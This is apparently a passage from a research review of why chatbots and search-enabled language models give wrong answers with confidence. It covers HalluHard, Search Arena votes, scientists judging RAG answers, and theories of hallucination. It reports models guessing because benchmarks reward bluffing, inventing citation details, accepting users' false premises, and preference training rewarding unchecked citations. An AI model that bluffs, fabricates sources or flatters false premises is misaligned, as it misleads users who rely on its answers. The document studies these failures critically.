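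*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested specialist research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases. Each tool gave false or wrongly sourced information in between 17% and 33% of its answers. *HalluHard* takes most of its legal questions from that study, but it measures failures per claim, and Claude and GPT-5.2 with search failed on 33% and 36% of claims. An answer contains many claims, so a model that fails on a third of its claims will have at least one failure in far more than a third of its answers. The similar percentages therefore don't show that general chatbots are about as reliable as the specialist tools were.

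### Which answers do users prefer?

For *Search Arena*, people asked their own questions and voted between two anonymous answers, both from models with web search. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes in this way in the spring of 2025. They then estimated how features of the answers went along with winning. In simplified form, the model is

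P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β × d))

where s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two language models, d is the standardized difference between their answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is the weight of that feature. If β is zero, the feature makes no difference. The last column of the table is calculated for two equally strong models whose answers differ by one unit on the feature.

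| Feature | β | Chance that the answer with more of it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations that are irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning. The obvious interpretation is that users like to see citations but rarely open them.

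The number of citations may well influence which answers users prefer, but the data can't establish this. The abstract describes such an influence, while the body of the paper calls the analysis purely correlational. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also cover more ground, and users may prefer it for that reason. The results on whether citations support the claims come from only about 800 conversations, and a language model judged the citations. It counted some claims as irrelevant that went only slightly beyond their source, which a reader might reasonably forgive.

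A vote also doesn't measure whether the user noticed an error. A user might see that one citation is useless and still prefer the answer as a whole. The scientists who compared OpenScholar's literature reviews with those of experts were likewise reporting a preference, which is a different measurement from accuracy.

A second experiment suggests that users value search for more than its visible links. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in a general chat contest, with and without search, and hid the links. The search version won 143 votes and the other 156, with 245 ties, so neither was clearly preferred overall. On factual questions, users still preferred the search version. When a version without search competed against search models that showed their links, it lost by 126 votes to 90. The links may have contributed to the loss, but the questions and opponents were different too.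 Showing everyone the same pairs of answers, with the links hidden for half the voters, would isolate the effect of the links.

Readers catch some errors. In a 2025 survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite, about half of the American adults who get news from chatbots said they had seen information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third found it difficult to tell what was true. These figures leave out any errors that readers didn't notice.

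### What scientists notice

People who know a document well should be the best at spotting errors in answers about it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a RAG system's answers about papers they had written themselves. Three experts helped build a list of error types, starting from 68 questions and answers. Ten more scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tested the list. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers, including three that drew on all of those papers.

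In the first part of a two-hour session, the ten scientists read the answers for the first time and commented freely out loud. In the second, they went through a list of questions based on the error types. The table shows how many scientists reported each kind of error in each part. For each error, the two numbers never add up to more than ten, so the second column presumably counts only people who hadn't already mentioned it.

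| Error | Noticed unaided | Noticed with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Gets details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstands the question | 8 | 1 |
| Treats each paper in isolation | 8 | 1 |
| Mixes up which paper said what | 3 | 2 |
| Answers a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Leaves out a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invents page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
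| Invents details of a citation | 1 | 8 |

The scientists were good at spotting errors about the content of their research. Fluency didn't stop all ten from noticing that the system had misinterpreted a paper. They mostly overlooked invented citation details, and the one person who caught these unaided did so because the system had got their own name wrong. (The table gives eight people for the checklist, but the text of the paper names only five, so the true number is uncertain.)

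This doesn't necessarily mean the citations looked convincing. Authors know their own findings by heart but probably not the page numbers or digital identifiers of the papers they cite, and they may not have thought these worth checking. An invented table number also does less harm than a false result, unless the reader needs it to find the evidence.

Answers to the wrong question may be more dangerous. One scientist asked how diffractive optics, a type of optical component, are made, and the system described their properties and uses instead. "Most everything here is true, but none of it is how they're made," the scientist said. Every statement in such an answer could have a correct citation. Only one of the ten scientists noticed a wrong-target error of this kind without help, and Chu and colleagues found the same error in reasoning traces.

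The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the checklist. Everyone used the checklist on their second reading, so they might have found some of the additional errors without it. A group that read the answers twice without the checklist would have provided a comparison. The table also doesn't show how many errors the scientists missed, because it counts the people who reported an error, not the errors in the answers. If someone reported no errors of a certain kind, the answers they read may not have contained any.

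The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model from 2023 that often fabricated parts of citations. Judging by *HalluHard*, current models with search do this much less. A checklist for them would probably be more useful if it had readers open the source and find the sentence that supports the claim. Readers who didn't write the papers would presumably also miss some of the content errors that their authors caught immediately, which several of the scientists worried about.

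### Why models give wrong answers with confidence

Researchers have proposed several causes, and they probably account for different errors.

The best-known proposal comes from Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). It has two parts, which Live in the Future, a technology website, summarizes. First, learning to predict the next word creates pressure to produce false statements even if the training text contains no errors, particularly about facts that appear rarely. Second, most tests then reward bluffing. Suppose that a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from a guess and zero from "I don't know", so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

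p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

The arithmetic is sound, but it shows what a model should do to maximize its score, not why a particular model bluffs. Fan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from a separate experiment, in which they asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers that were either obscure or invented. The models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented, and more likely to make something up when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about real items because they have some chance of being right. The results fit the theory, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that models recognize a familiar name and mistake this for knowing the facts. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to train copies of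 the same model with different penalties for wrong answers.

Models also differ widely in how often they bluff, though their developers compete on many of the same tests. The website Live in the Future gives "hallucination rates" of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-5.5 also answered 57% of the questions correctly, so the 86% must be a share of the other 43%. That means it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%. It gave roughly 0.65 wrong answers for every right one, not the 1.5 that the website calculates. The spread between the three models suggests that a developer can reduce bluffing substantially even while public leaderboards reward it.

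The news study's ordinary questions had no option for insufficient information, so a chatbot whose search had failed could only gain by guessing. Those errors show that the searches failed, but they aren't good evidence that the same chatbots would present guesses as facts in a normal conversation.

Training on human preferences may be another cause. Developers commonly have people choose between pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind people chose. If people choose long answers with many citations and don't check them, the training will reward length and citations whether or not the claims have support. The *Search Arena* votes suggest that people do tend to prefer such answers. Suzgun and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

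Neither study shows that preference training caused the unsupported claims in *HalluHard* or the errors about the news. Supporting citations were also associated with winning votes, so the same training could make models more accurate. GPT-5.2 failed less often than GPT-5 on *HalluHard* (58.8% against 71.8%, both without thinking or search), and developers presumably used human preferences to train both. A convincing test would compare two copies of a model, one trained on votes people cast without opening the links and the other on votes they cast after opening them.

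Training on answers that people consider good may also cause errors. *FLAME* (2024), cited by Fan and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on human-labelled data can make a model less factual when the data contains knowledge that is new to the model. This may be because the model learns to make confident statements about things it doesn't know.

Suzgun and colleagues attribute errors on false premises to a kind of sycophancy, in which the chatbot accepts the user's version of events and then looks for evidence that fits. That is plausible, but their test can't distinguish sycophancy from inattention. A chatbot that searches for Project 2025 and finds the 53% on a page about it may simply not check which organization the figure came from.

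In many errors, the chatbot had a source that appeared to answer the question, so no such explanation is needed. To answer correctly about the Indian sailors, it would have had to detect the conflict between two sources or find the Hindi article. A penalty for guessing or better preference data would not have helped much.

Outside the coding questions, failure rates in *HalluHard* rose with each follow-up question, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes. In the coding conversations, the failure rate fell, apparently because users' questions became narrower and left less room for invention.
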